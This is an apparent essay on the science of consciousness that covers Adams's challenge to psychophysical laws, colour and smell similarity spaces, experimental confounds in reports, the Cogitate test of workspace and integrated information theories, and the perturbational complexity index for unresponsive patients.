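These disputes may last a long time. According to Mørch, most philosophers and theorists regard consciousness as purely physical, while a significant minority do not. Much research can go ahead without an answer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, separates the hard problem from what David Bourget has called the mapping problem. The hard problem is to say what experience fundamentally is and why there is any. The mapping problem is to find out which physical or functional features go with which experiences.

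Work on the mapping problem must assume that there is a lawlike connection between a system's features and its experiences, and that investigators can discover it. Physicalists and panpsychists can accept this, as can dualists who believe in psychophysical laws. Chandaria and colleagues set aside a few views that conflict with it: that mind and body have no lawful connection, that the connection is beyond human understanding, and that whether a system has experiences is a brute fact independent of its organisation. They do not claim that these views are false, only that no examination of a system could reveal its experiences if one of them were true.

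They also reject epiphenomenalism, on the grounds that experiences without effects leave no evidence. This makes it difficult to include Chalmers's proposal, as they intend to, because dualism leads to epiphenomenalism if physical events have only physical causes, as Pautz notes. A dualist could answer that a report can be good evidence of an experience that did not cause it, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm. Low pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and a brain state could likewise cause both the report and the experience. But people learned to trust barometers by checking whether storms followed. Each of us can make a similar check only on our own experience, and an epiphenomenalist has to explain how even that check works if the experience has no effect on what we conclude.

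The experiments are the same for everyone who accepts the assumption. Neuroscientists can look for the brain activity that goes with pain and not just with the detection of an injury, measure how the pain's intensity changes with that activity, and find out which alterations to a brain leave the pain unchanged. A dualist will take the result as a law of nature, a ground physicalist as a necessary dependence, and an identity physicalist as the discovery of what pain is. All three can use it to predict what other patients will feel.

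Metaphysics could still affect which mapping someone prefers when two fit the same data. Someone who thinks the laws are fundamental has reason to prefer the mapping with the simpler and more exact physical term. Someone who thinks experiences are brain states has less reason to do so, because many real things, such as livers, have no simple description in physics. If one mapping included only a pattern of signals and the other also included the chemistry of living cells, these two people might make different predictions about the surgeon's patient from the same experiments.

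## Matching the structure of experience to the structure of brain activity

People want to use a law of consciousness to find out whether someone is having any experience and, if so, which one. An anaesthetist wants to know whether a motionless patient is conscious at all. The surgeon with the artificial piece of cortex assumes that the patient is conscious and wants to know which experience the patient has when looking at a tomato. Answering one question may not help answer the other. For example, a brain scan might show that a sleeper is dreaming without showing whether the dream contains a red door or the smell of coffee.

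Experimenters can study which experience goes with which brain state by showing a volunteer red and then green and comparing the brain activity, but the resulting list of pairs is only a collection of correlates. A law would need a formula that covers the whole list and extends to experiences that nobody has studied yet. The philosopher Robert Adams argued that no such formula exists.

### Adams's argument

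Adams (1987), in *Flavors, Colors, and God*, asked why red things look the way they do and not the way yellow things do. Suppose that a pattern of electrical activity R in the brain causes the look of red, and a pattern Y causes the look of yellow. Adams accepted that neuroscientists could establish both facts, but he wanted to know why R causes the look of red when it might have caused the look of yellow, a foul smell or no experience at all. He thought God's choice could explain this but no law of nature could. Someone who rejects the theology can still accept the claim about laws. Pautz uses Adams's argument to oppose dualism and thinks philosophers have unduly neglected the argument.

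A law that explains why brain state R goes with red has to be more general than that one fact, so it can't mention only R and red. It has to describe brain states and qualities in broader terms, from which we could work out that R goes with red. One way to find such terms would be to break qualities down into simpler parts. Orange, for example, may be made up of red and yellow, but that still leaves red and yellow to explain. Leibniz went further and held that tastes and colours are confused perceptions of tiny shapes and motions. Adams replied that sweetness seems to have no such parts. If our tongues were sensitive enough to perceive the shapes of sugar molecules, we would have a new experience, and the old one would remain unexplained.

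The other way is to give each quality a number, much as musicians can place notes on a scale of pitch. The law would then have the form

If F(p) = S(q), then p causes q

Here p is a physical state, q is a quality of experience, F turns physical measurements into a number and S turns the quality into a number. If F gives 41 for a brain state and S gives 41 for the taste of onion, that brain state causes the taste of onion. For colours, F and S could each give three numbers, to match hue, brightness and saturation.

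Adams required that we be able to work out S from the experiences alone, without knowing which brain states go with them. Otherwise, a researcher could find out which brain state goes with the taste of onion, measure it at 41, and then give onion the number 41. The formula would be true, but it would explain nothing, because the researcher would have built it from the pairing it was meant to explain.

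He also saw a problem on the physical side, because if F were voltage, every electrical discharge in the universe would be accompanied by some experience, including those in a car's spark plugs. But he was willing to suppose that a better choice of F would be zero everywhere outside nervous systems. His main objection was that S does not exist. Pitches and hues fall into a natural order, but he could find none for the flavours of chocolate, anise and hazelnut, or for the feelings of moderate warmth, moderate coolness and a gentle stroke on the skin. Even a perfect scale for each sense would not relate one sense to another, and a complete S would have to specify, for example, whether the taste of anise comes between blue and the smell of rotten eggs.

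According to one theory, the visual system codes colour along a red–green axis and a blue–yellow axis. Adams allowed that this might explain why the neural pattern for orange fits the experience of orange better than the experience of red. But the explanation assumes that these patterns go with colours, and he wanted to know why they don't go with smells.

David Lewis objected that a materialist has no correlation to explain, because the look of red simply is a physical state. Adams replied with an example in *Qualia* (1995), named for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He had gone to see a painting that he knew from reproductions and did not much like, mainly out of curiosity about how it looked. He learned what the experience was like while knowing almost nothing about his brain, and he thought Lewis's view had no room for such knowledge. An identity physicalist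 could say that Adams had learned about a brain state without recognising it as one. Even so, researchers would want a more compact account than a list of which brain states are which experiences.

### From one similarity space to another

The main reply to Adams is that a law doesn't need a single scale. The experiences of one sense form a space in which similar experiences lie close together, so orange is near red and far from blue. Patterns of brain activity also form a space, in which two patterns are close if the same cells respond at similar rates. A law could map the neural space onto the space of experiences while preserving the distances. Chalmers's principle of structural coherence gives reason to expect roughly this kind of match.

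In *How Is (Constitutive) Primitive Russellian Monism Better Than Dualism?*, Pautz gives a candidate law for colour experience. In simplified form, if area V4 of someone's visual cortex is in state N, the person experiences the colour f(N), where the function f preserves similarities. His law for pain links its intensity to activity in the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), which handles touch and bodily sensation.

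The colour law is more than a list because once researchers have worked out f from a few colours, they can predict others. A pattern halfway between those for red and yellow should correspond to orange, even if nobody has recorded it before. The law also satisfies Adams's rule about S, since people can judge how alike two colours look without knowing anything about V4.

It does not give Adams everything he asked for, because colour and pain each have their own law. Pautz doubts that all such laws can be derived from a few basic principles. Until somebody sketches such a derivation, he finds the idea no more plausible than that the axioms of arithmetic entail the laws of physics.

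### Colour, pain and smell in the brain

In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz argues that the brain is a much better place to look for the physical side of the mapping than the light that surfaces reflect or the chemicals in food. Orange seems to contain red and yellow, while some shades of red seem to contain no other colour, but nothing in the reflected light corresponds to this difference. Surfaces that look alike also need not reflect light in similar ways. In contrast, the similarities among tastes largely match the similarities among the responses they produce across many nerve fibres.

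For colour, Pautz relies on a brain-imaging study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009). They showed volunteers eight colours while a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. A computer could then identify which colour a volunteer was looking at from the recorded activity, most accurately in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. But similar colours produced the most similar patterns in V4 and a neighbouring area called VO1, not in V1, and the patterns in those two areas followed the order of the hues. The researchers could also reconstruct colours that they had left out when fitting their model.

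The contrast between V1 and V4 shows that an area can carry plenty of information about colour without its activity having the structure of colour experience, so accurate decoding alone does not show where to look for the law. The structure in V4 makes it a better candidate than V1, but does not show that V4 activity is sufficient for seeing colour, since V4 might pass the structure on to another area that matters more.

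The brain activity that accompanies seeing a colour also seems to be similar from person to person. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows, and then predicted from brain activity which colour a person was seeing. Bartels said the results can't show how it feels to see red.

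Pain has a simpler structure if we consider only its intensity. In S. S. Stevens's experiments, the felt strength of an electric shock grew much faster than the current. Pautz holds that the nervous system amplifies the incoming signal, so that firing rates in S1 double when the pain does. He cites *Pain Intensity Processing Within the Human Brain* (1999), in which Robert Coghill and colleagues applied painful heat of different strengths to volunteers, asked them to rate the pain, and measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography.

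Coghill and colleagues found that blood flow increased with people's pain ratings in the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions. This supports a law that more activity goes with more pain. It gives less support to a law that pain is exactly proportional to firing rate, because blood flow is only a rough guide to how fast cells fire. It also gives no reason to include S1 in the law and leave out the insula, since activity in both rises with the pain. Coghill and colleagues suggested that people can still feel how strong a pain is after extensive damage to the cortex because the activity is so widespread. If so, a law that mentioned only S1 would fail for some of these patients.

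Smell is the harder test, because Adams doubted that smells have any natural order. In *Odor Quality Coding and Categorization in Human Posterior Piriform Cortex* (2009), James Howard and colleagues scanned people as they smelled various odours. The piriform cortex is one of the first parts of the brain to receive signals about smell. In its rear part, odours that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns of activity. The researchers did not find this in the front part, or in two other regions that respond to smells. At least some of the similarities people report between smells therefore correspond to similarities in brain activity, even if nobody can order smells along a scale.

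### Matching from distances alone

In all these studies, the experimenters knew which stimulus went with which pattern. A stricter test of the structural approach is whether stimuli and patterns can be matched using the distances alone.

Suppose someone has three experiences, A, B and C, whose similarities place them on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. The distance is then 1 from A to B, 2 from B to C, and 3 from A to C. Suppose also that a scanner picks out three brain states, x, y and z, that lie at the same distances from one another. There are six ways to pair the experiences with the brain states. For each two experiences, we subtract the distance between their brain states from the distance between the experiences and square the result. The pairing's score is the sum of the three squares. For example, if A goes with z, B with y and C with x, the differences are 1 − 2, 2 − 1 and 3 − 3,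 so the score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The last column gives the scores when both the experiences and the brain states lie at 0, 1 and 2.

| Brain states paired with A, B, C | Mismatch at 0, 1, 3 | Mismatch at 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 0 |
| z, y, x | 2 | 0 |
| y, x, z | 2 | 2 |
| x, z, y | 8 | 2 |
| y, z, x | 6 | 2 |
| z, x, y | 6 | 2 |

Suppose three experiences lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, where distance represents how different they are, and three brain states are spaced the same way. Only one pairing of experiences with brain states preserves every distance, so we can work out from the distances alone which brain state goes with which experience. If the positions are 0, 1 and 2 instead, the middle experience still has to go with the middle brain state, but we can swap the pairings at the two ends without changing any distance.

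Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied the same idea to 93 colours, comparing people with other people instead of with brain states. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people how much the colours in various pairs differed. They then drew two separate groups of 128 people, turned each group's answers into a set of distances between colours, and had a computer match the two sets without telling it which colour was which. There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible one-to-one pairings of 93 colours, too many to check, so the program gave each colour in one group a probability of corresponding to each colour in the other, and adjusted the probabilities to reduce the mismatch. It ran 200 times for each pair of groups, and the researchers kept the result with the lowest mismatch. They then checked whether the program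 had matched one group's red with the other's.

They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random pairs of groups for each kind of comparison. The percentages below are averages over the 20 pairs, but each correlation between the two sets of distances comes from one example.

| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the five best | Correlation of distances |
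|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

Typical and colour-blind people arrange colours in broadly the same way, as the correlation of 0.66 suggests. But reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups, and this local difference was probably enough to make the matching fail. The method is therefore sensitive to differences that a correlation can hide.

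The method has so far worked only for groups. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible colour pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take over 4,000 judgements from each. Group averages could easily hide a few people in every hundred who arranged colours unusually. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, said in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study could not show anything about individual differences.

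### The inverted spectrum

In the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, two people's colour experiences are swapped. In a modern version, a tomato looks to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so they never disagree. The case works like the swap at 0, 1 and 2. The hues can be arranged in a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. If the circle were perfectly even, we could flip it so that red and green changed places while yellow and blue stayed put, and no judgement of similarity would change.

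Actual colours are less even than that. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone whose experiences of the two were swapped would describe the yellow as darker. The matching experiment suggests that other swaps would also show up. If some large-scale swap had preserved nearly all the distances, they would not have favoured the correct matching over the swapped one, and the computer would probably have chosen wrongly in many of the 20 comparisons between typical groups. It did far better than chance in all 20. The pooled judgements therefore seem to resemble the case of 0, 1 and 3.

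This counts against a swap among the same set of colours, but it does not rule out that another person has different qualities in the same arrangement. Three experiences that you have never had, and could not imagine, might also lie at 0, 1 and 3. The distances between them would match those between yours, so no judgement of similarity would reveal the difference. Similarly, we can use the function f from V4 to colours to place a brain state between the one for red and the one for yellow, but f can't explain why the experiences there are colours at all, which is what Adams wanted to know.

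Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but do not claim that it is sufficient. They point out that large language models also produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision, but that this does not show that the models see colours. Allen uses the same example in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* to argue against the view that people with the same structure must have the same experiences.

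Some researchers go further and identify a quality with its place in the structure. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences, such as being closer to orange than to blue. If this is right, nothing is left to explain once the structures match. But in the earlier example of experiences at 0, 1 and 2, the two end experiences have the same relations, since each is at a distance of 1 from the middle and 2 from the other end. Defining them by distances alone would count them as the same quality, although the person who has them can tell them apart. Supporters can answer that real experiences have many more relations, including relations to other senses, and that these would distinguish such pairs. That may well be true, but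 it shows only that each quality has its own place in the structure. The claim that a quality is nothing more than its place needs a separate argument.

The same gap arises with the surgeon's patient. The silicon device sends the same signals as the old tissue, so the patient's judgements of similarity stay the same. If the device also copies the tissue's inner activity closely enough, the distances between its states stay the same too. A law that mentioned only distances would then imply that red still looks the same to the patient. But someone who thinks that living tissue matters could accept all these measurements and still hold that the silicon states come with different qualities of experience, or with none.

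### Whether smells have a single space

A similarity space can be used in a law only if it reflects the experiences themselves rather than how the experimenter asked about them. Colour appears to meet this condition. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults arranged colours in nearly the same way, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal with age.

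Even the evidence from colour is open to doubt. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that noisier answers from the younger children could explain the small age differences in that study, and that it is unclear what such judgements reveal about the qualities of experience. Someone could call orange and red similar because they know the two are neighbours in the rainbow, and Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge may affect the answers.

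Smell is much harder. Pautz suggests that there may be no unique, objectively valid space of smells. Someone who compares lemon, mint and roast chicken by how fresh they smell will put lemon next to mint, while someone who compares them by how much they smell like dinner might put lemon next to the chicken. Neither is mistaken, and smell has no agreed list of dimensions, like hue, brightness and saturation for colour, to settle which comparison to use. Flavours raise a similar problem. According to *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026), nobody can easily predict whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white, which makes similarity experiments more informative for taste and smell than for colour.

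If researchers chose the arrangement of smells that best fits activity in the piriform cortex, they would be using the brain to decide the structure of the experience. This would break Adams's rule that S must not depend on the correlation it is supposed to explain. They could reduce the problem by choosing the arrangement with one set of smells and testing it on another. The law would then make predictions that could turn out false, so it would no longer merely restate the data. Researchers still wouldn't know whether they had found the one true space of smells or only the most convenient of several.

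The relation between the senses is still the hardest part of Adams's challenge. Kawakita and colleagues propose asking people to compare experiences across senses as well as within them, for example a musical note with a colour. They expect notes to resemble other notes more than they resemble colours, so each sense would form its own cluster in one large space. This would avoid having to put anise, blue and rotten eggs in a single line, since a space needs only the distances between them. If people can give stable answers to such questions, which is unclear, one law might cover several senses. If their answers change with the wording, each sense will probably need its own law, and those laws would not explain why activity in one part of the brain goes with colours and activity in another part goes with smells.

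## How proposed laws are tested on people

Surgeons have treated a few people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter briefly shows such a patient a picture of a key to the left of where the patient is looking, only the right half of the brain receives it. The patient usually denies seeing anything, because speech mostly comes from the left half. But the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out a key from a tray of objects. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the patient's brain and still infer different laws of consciousness from this experiment, if one concludes from the patient's denial that nobody experienced the key and the other concludes from the hand's choice that somebody did.

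A law of consciousness links a condition of the brain to an experience, but instruments measure only the brain. A researcher in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* says, "I don't ever observe your experience." Every test of such a law faces some version of this problem.

### Which reports count as evidence

To test a law, researchers need a rule for inferring experience from behaviour. A simple one is that a person saw a letter if and only if they say so. Suppose a volunteer looks at very faint letters, each an X or an O, and on 100 trials says that nothing was there. The experimenter asks for a guess anyway, and the volunteer guesses right 70 times. Someone with no information about the letters would get about 50, so some information must have reached the volunteer's brain. The score is consistent with the brain using that information without any experience of the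 letters, but also with the volunteer having a faint glimpse each time and not thinking it counted as seeing.

A stricter rule would count a letter as unseen only when the guesses are no better than chance. This deals with volunteers who are too cautious to say "yes", but it also makes unconscious perception almost impossible to find, because it treats any information that improves a guess as a sign of experience. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to V1 can locate or identify objects in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, find blindsight intriguing because people seem to use visual information without experiencing it, though they note that some researchers dispute this. The stricter rule would settle the dispute by definition, since it would count these people as having seen the objects.

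No experiment can directly check a rule for detecting experience, since that would require another way to detect it. Early users of thermometers had a similar problem. They couldn't check that mercury expands evenly with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted, so they compared instruments and relied on the ones that agreed. Researchers can likewise compare what people say, which buttons they press and what they later remember. These nearly always agree when a healthy adult looks at a bright picture. The rule is much less well supported for faint pictures, damaged brains and patients who can't respond, which are the cases where people most want a law.

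### Comparing seen with unseen

Much of the evidence about neural correlates comes from comparing trials on which people report a stimulus with trials on which they do not. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The experimenter flashes a word for about 30 milliseconds and follows it with a jumble of shapes that makes it hard to see.
2. The experimenter adjusts the timing until the volunteer reports the word on about half of the trials.
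3. A scanner or a set of electrodes records brain activity on every trial, and the volunteer says each time whether they saw the word.
4. The researchers average the activity for "seen" and for "unseen" trials, then subtract the second average from the first.

The same light reaches the eye on both kinds of trial, so the stimulus can't explain the difference. But the experience is not the only thing left that could. A volunteer who was paying attention just before the flash is more likely to see the word, and one who has seen it goes on to recognise it, remember it and prepare an answer. The subtraction therefore gives a sum:

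seen − unseen = preconditions + experience + consequences

Cleeremans and colleagues list several of these confounds, including memory, the act of reporting, and the stronger brain signals that seen stimuli often produce. If prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is more active on "seen" trials, that activity might be part of the basis of the experience, or it might only reflect the choice of which button to press.

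Binocular rivalry also keeps the stimulus constant. The experimenter shows a different image to each eye, for example a face to the left and a house to the right, and the viewer sees one image at a time, alternating every few seconds. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes new recordings from macaques and people during rivalry. Groups of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, and in the prefrontal cortex switched between representing the seen image and the unseen one roughly every 60 milliseconds. That would mean about 50 switches during three seconds in which the viewer steadily saw a face. If so, prefrontal activity can represent an image that the viewer does not see, and a law would have to specify what else seeing requires.

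### Taking away the report

One way to exclude the consequences of experience from the measurements is to stop asking for reports during the recording. In *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012) gave volunteers a demanding task while short lines in the background sometimes formed a square. After 240 squares, the researchers asked whether the volunteers had noticed any patterns, and more than half had not. When the volunteers repeated the task, all of them noticed the squares, presumably because the question had alerted them, but the squares were still irrelevant to the task. In a third phase, the task was to respond to the squares.

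Scalp recordings showed three kinds of activity. A difference between squares and random lines at 220 to 260 milliseconds appeared whether or not people noticed the squares. Another, at 300 to 340 milliseconds over the back of the head, appeared only when people noticed the squares. Several later differences appeared only when the squares mattered to the task. An ordinary comparison of seen and unseen squares, with a button press after each, would have mixed the later activity with the rest.

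In *Binocular Rivalry: Frontal Activity Relates to Introspection and Action But Not to Perception*, Frässle and colleagues (2014) tracked rivalry without needing people to report what they saw. They inferred which image a person was seeing from pupil size and eye movements, using moving patterns that the eyes follow involuntarily. When volunteers reported each switch, frontal areas were among those that responded. When they only watched, the differences in frontal activity disappeared, but those in occipital and parietal areas, further back in the brain, remained.

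Designs of this kind still depend on reports. Researchers know that eye movements follow the image a person sees because people in other sessions said which image they saw. In the experiment with squares, volunteers answered for a whole block of trials at once, so nobody knows whether they saw each square. People may also silently comment on what they see without being asked. But the results do show that some frontal activity in earlier experiments accompanied the task rather than the experience, which matters for any law that mentions the front of the brain.

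### Two candidate laws

Global workspace theory began as an idea from computer science. Many specialised processes work separately and without consciousness, but they are all connected to a shared workspace, and whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all of them. Suppose a clock ticks while you are reading. Your auditory system may register each tick without your noticing. If a tick enters the workspace, you can count it, remember it or complain about it. Put as a law, the theory would read:

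- A content is conscious at a given time if and only if the subject's brain is then broadcasting it across a global workspace.

The neural version, global neuronal workspace theory, includes a mechanism called ignition. When a signal passes a threshold, widely separated neurons start exciting one another and keep the signal going. Cleeremans and colleagues point out that the theory does not yet specify exactly what counts as a global workspace. A broadcast must reach many processes, but it is unclear how many, or which ones. As with a law about neurons, therefore, nobody can apply this law to an unfamiliar system until somebody defines its terms.

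Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience. Every experience is a particular one that excludes many others, and every experience is unified, so the theory requires a physical system whose parts affect one another in a way that is both specific and unified. As a law:

- A system has an experience if and only if its cause–effect structure is a maximum of integrated information. The amount, phi, gives the level of consciousness, and the form of the structure gives the character of the experience.

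A simplified calculation with two switches, each on or off and updating once a second, shows what phi measures. In one machine each switch copies its own last state, and in another each copies the other's. In both machines the pair's present state determines which of four states comes next, which is two bits of information. The next step is to cut the connections between the switches and replace any missing signal with random noise.

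| Machine | Information from the whole | Information from the separated parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch copies itself | 2 bits | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 0 |
| Each switch copies the other | 2 bits | 0 + 0 = 0 bits | 2 bits |

The first machine is two independent switches. The second works as a whole, because neither switch's future depends on that switch alone. Computing the full version of phi also involves considering causes and finding the cut that makes the least difference. A system of n elements can be cut in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten elements and more than 10²⁹ for a hundred, so nobody can compute phi for a brain. The word "maximum" in the law means that, among overlapping groups of neurons with integrated information, only the group with the most has an experience.

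Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting, which is something a system does, while integrated information theory ties it to phi, which depends on how the system's parts physically affect one another. The theories therefore disagree about whether computers could be conscious. Critics of integrated information theory add that two systems could behave identically but differ in phi, in which case no report would reveal the difference.

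### The Cogitate experiment

In 1998 Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch that in 25 years science would still not have found the seat of consciousness in the brain. *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that Koch conceded. Both men were by then involved in an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, which brought supporters of the two theories together with neutral researchers. The supporters agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure, and the neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

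*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 256 participants, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, which shows where brain activity occurs, and 102 sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields and show when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which recorded both location and timing precisely, but only where surgeons had placed them.

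Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each appeared in one of three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants watched for two particular targets. When these were a face and an object, for example, letters were irrelevant to the task. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people still saw them. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a letter when participants didn't have to respond to it.

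Neither integrated information theory nor workspace theory makes a direct prediction about brain regions, so the consortium based its measurements on anatomical assumptions made by each theory's supporters. Supporters of integrated information theory think the dense, grid-like connections at the back of the cortex produce the most integrated information. Supporters of workspace theory think the prefrontal cortex is an essential part of the workspace.

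| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The back of the cortex carries the contents, and prefrontal activity adds no further information | Yes |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back lasts as long as the stimulus | Yes for category, no for orientation |
| Integrated information | Early and later visual areas stay synchronised throughout | No |
| Workspace | Prefrontal activity carries the contents | Yes for category, no for identity, little or no sign of orientation |
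| Workspace | Prefrontal activity flares up when the stimulus appears and when it vanishes | Only when it appears |
| Workspace | Prefrontal and visual areas synchronise briefly, after 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | No on the agreed measure, yes on another |

A computer could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using the electrodes implanted at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time using the prefrontal ones. When it had to tell left, right and front views of faces apart, where guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, the electrodes at the back again gave about 95 per cent, but the prefrontal ones gave no usable information. The magnetic recordings gave 35 per cent for prefrontal areas, and even that may reflect signals from other areas. Participants presumably saw which way each face was pointing, so if the prefrontal cortex has to broadcast everything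 a person experiences, the computer should have been able to read the direction from prefrontal activity.

The workspace prediction about time failed more clearly. The theory predicts that a face shown for 1.5 seconds triggers only two bursts of prefrontal activity, one when it appears and another when a blank screen replaces it. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pair. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could have detected them. A more open-ended search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted.

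Integrated information theory narrowly passed its test of duration. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the stimulus lasted, including only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. The agreed criteria were lenient, requiring success with only one feature of the stimulus. The theory failed its test of synchrony. Early visual areas did synchronise with areas that respond to faces or objects, but for less than 0.75 seconds, at lower frequencies than the theory's supporters had predicted, and mostly as a direct reaction to the stimulus.

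### How each side answered

Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is sufficient for experience and that prefrontal broadcasting is unnecessary. They blamed the missing synchrony on the recordings. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas V1 and V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex, and they argued that the analysis included electrodes unlikely to be relevant. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies.

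The shortage of electrodes is a weakness. The suggestion about frequencies is less convincing, because it replaces the prediction after the result is known. The positive claim also goes further than the evidence, because finding the information in an area does not show that activity there is sufficient for the experience, as with colour in V1 and V4. Participants' prefrontal cortex was working the whole time, so the experiment can't show what would happen without it.

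*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply from defenders of the workspace theory, counts the burst of prefrontal activity at the start of each stimulus as a success for the theory, particularly since it occurred even when the stimulus was irrelevant to the task. It puts the predicted window at 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the 300 to 500 in the agreed predictions. It also objects that participants saw every stimulus clearly, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

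That objection is partly right. Without unseen stimuli, the experiment could not show whether broadcasting is sufficient for experience. But the law also makes broadcasting necessary, and clearly visible stimuli are a good way to test that. If people plainly experience a face's orientation and nothing broadcasts it, the law is false. A supporter could still say that the electrodes missed a few prefrontal neurons that carried the orientation, or that the workspace is somewhere else. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of both theories can change the claim about anatomy and keep the mathematical or computational core. The law and the anatomical assumption together imply the prediction, so when the prediction fails, either one could be false.

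Other collaborations may make that move harder. The University of Birmingham announced in *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* that the consortium was analysing a second large experiment. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can place electrodes more freely in animals, which gives better recordings, but the measurement assumption is weaker because animals can't describe what they see.

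A collaboration called INTREPID is testing a more central claim of integrated information theory in mice. The theory holds that experience depends on what neurons could do as well as on what they are doing. A silent neuron can still contribute because it would have fired if its inputs had been different, but it can't contribute if an experimenter has disabled it. The INTREPID team uses light to disable neurons in the visual cortex that are already inactive, and checks whether the mouse's perception changes. If perception changed while activity in the rest of the brain stayed the same, any law based only on activity would be wrong.

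### A measure for patients who cannot answer

Doctors need to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, even without an agreed theory of consciousness. Marcello Massimini and colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index for this purpose. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse to the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. A computer converts the response into a table of ones and zeros showing where and when the cortex was significantly active, then measures how much the table can be compressed.

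Twelve digits are enough to show how this works. The computer reads a string from left to right and cuts it into the shortest pieces that have not occurred before. The string 010101010101 gives only three pieces (0, 1 and then the rest, which repeats what came earlier). The string 011010001110 gives six (0, 1, 10, 100, 0111 and a leftover 0). If c is the number of pieces, L the number of digits and H a correction for how evenly the digits divide into ones and zeros, the index is

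PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

A pulse produces a simple table if it stays in one spot or makes activity across the whole cortex rise and fall together. The index is high only when the pulse spreads and different places respond in different ways. This requirement reflects the idea behind integrated information theory, but Cleeremans and colleagues stress that the index does not measure or approximate phi, and that the results also fit workspace theory.

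Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity*, first calibrated the index on 150 people who could report, some of whom had brain injuries. They counted people as conscious if they were awake, or if they described an experience after waking from a dream or from the anaesthetic ketamine. They counted people as unconscious if they reported nothing after deep sleep or other anaesthetics. A threshold of 0.31 separated the two conditions without error, but the researchers had chosen it using the same people.

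They then applied it to patients who could not communicate.

| Group | Above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Minimally conscious patients, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Patients in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness | 9 of 43 (21%) |

Researchers can partly check the result against behaviour, but only for the minimally conscious patients. The nine vegetative patients may have been having experiences they could not express, or their brains may have kept a complex response to the pulse after experience had gone. The calibration gives some reason to believe they were conscious, since no unconscious person in the original group scored that high. But the calibration also depends on memory, because someone who wakes from an anaesthetic and reports nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it.

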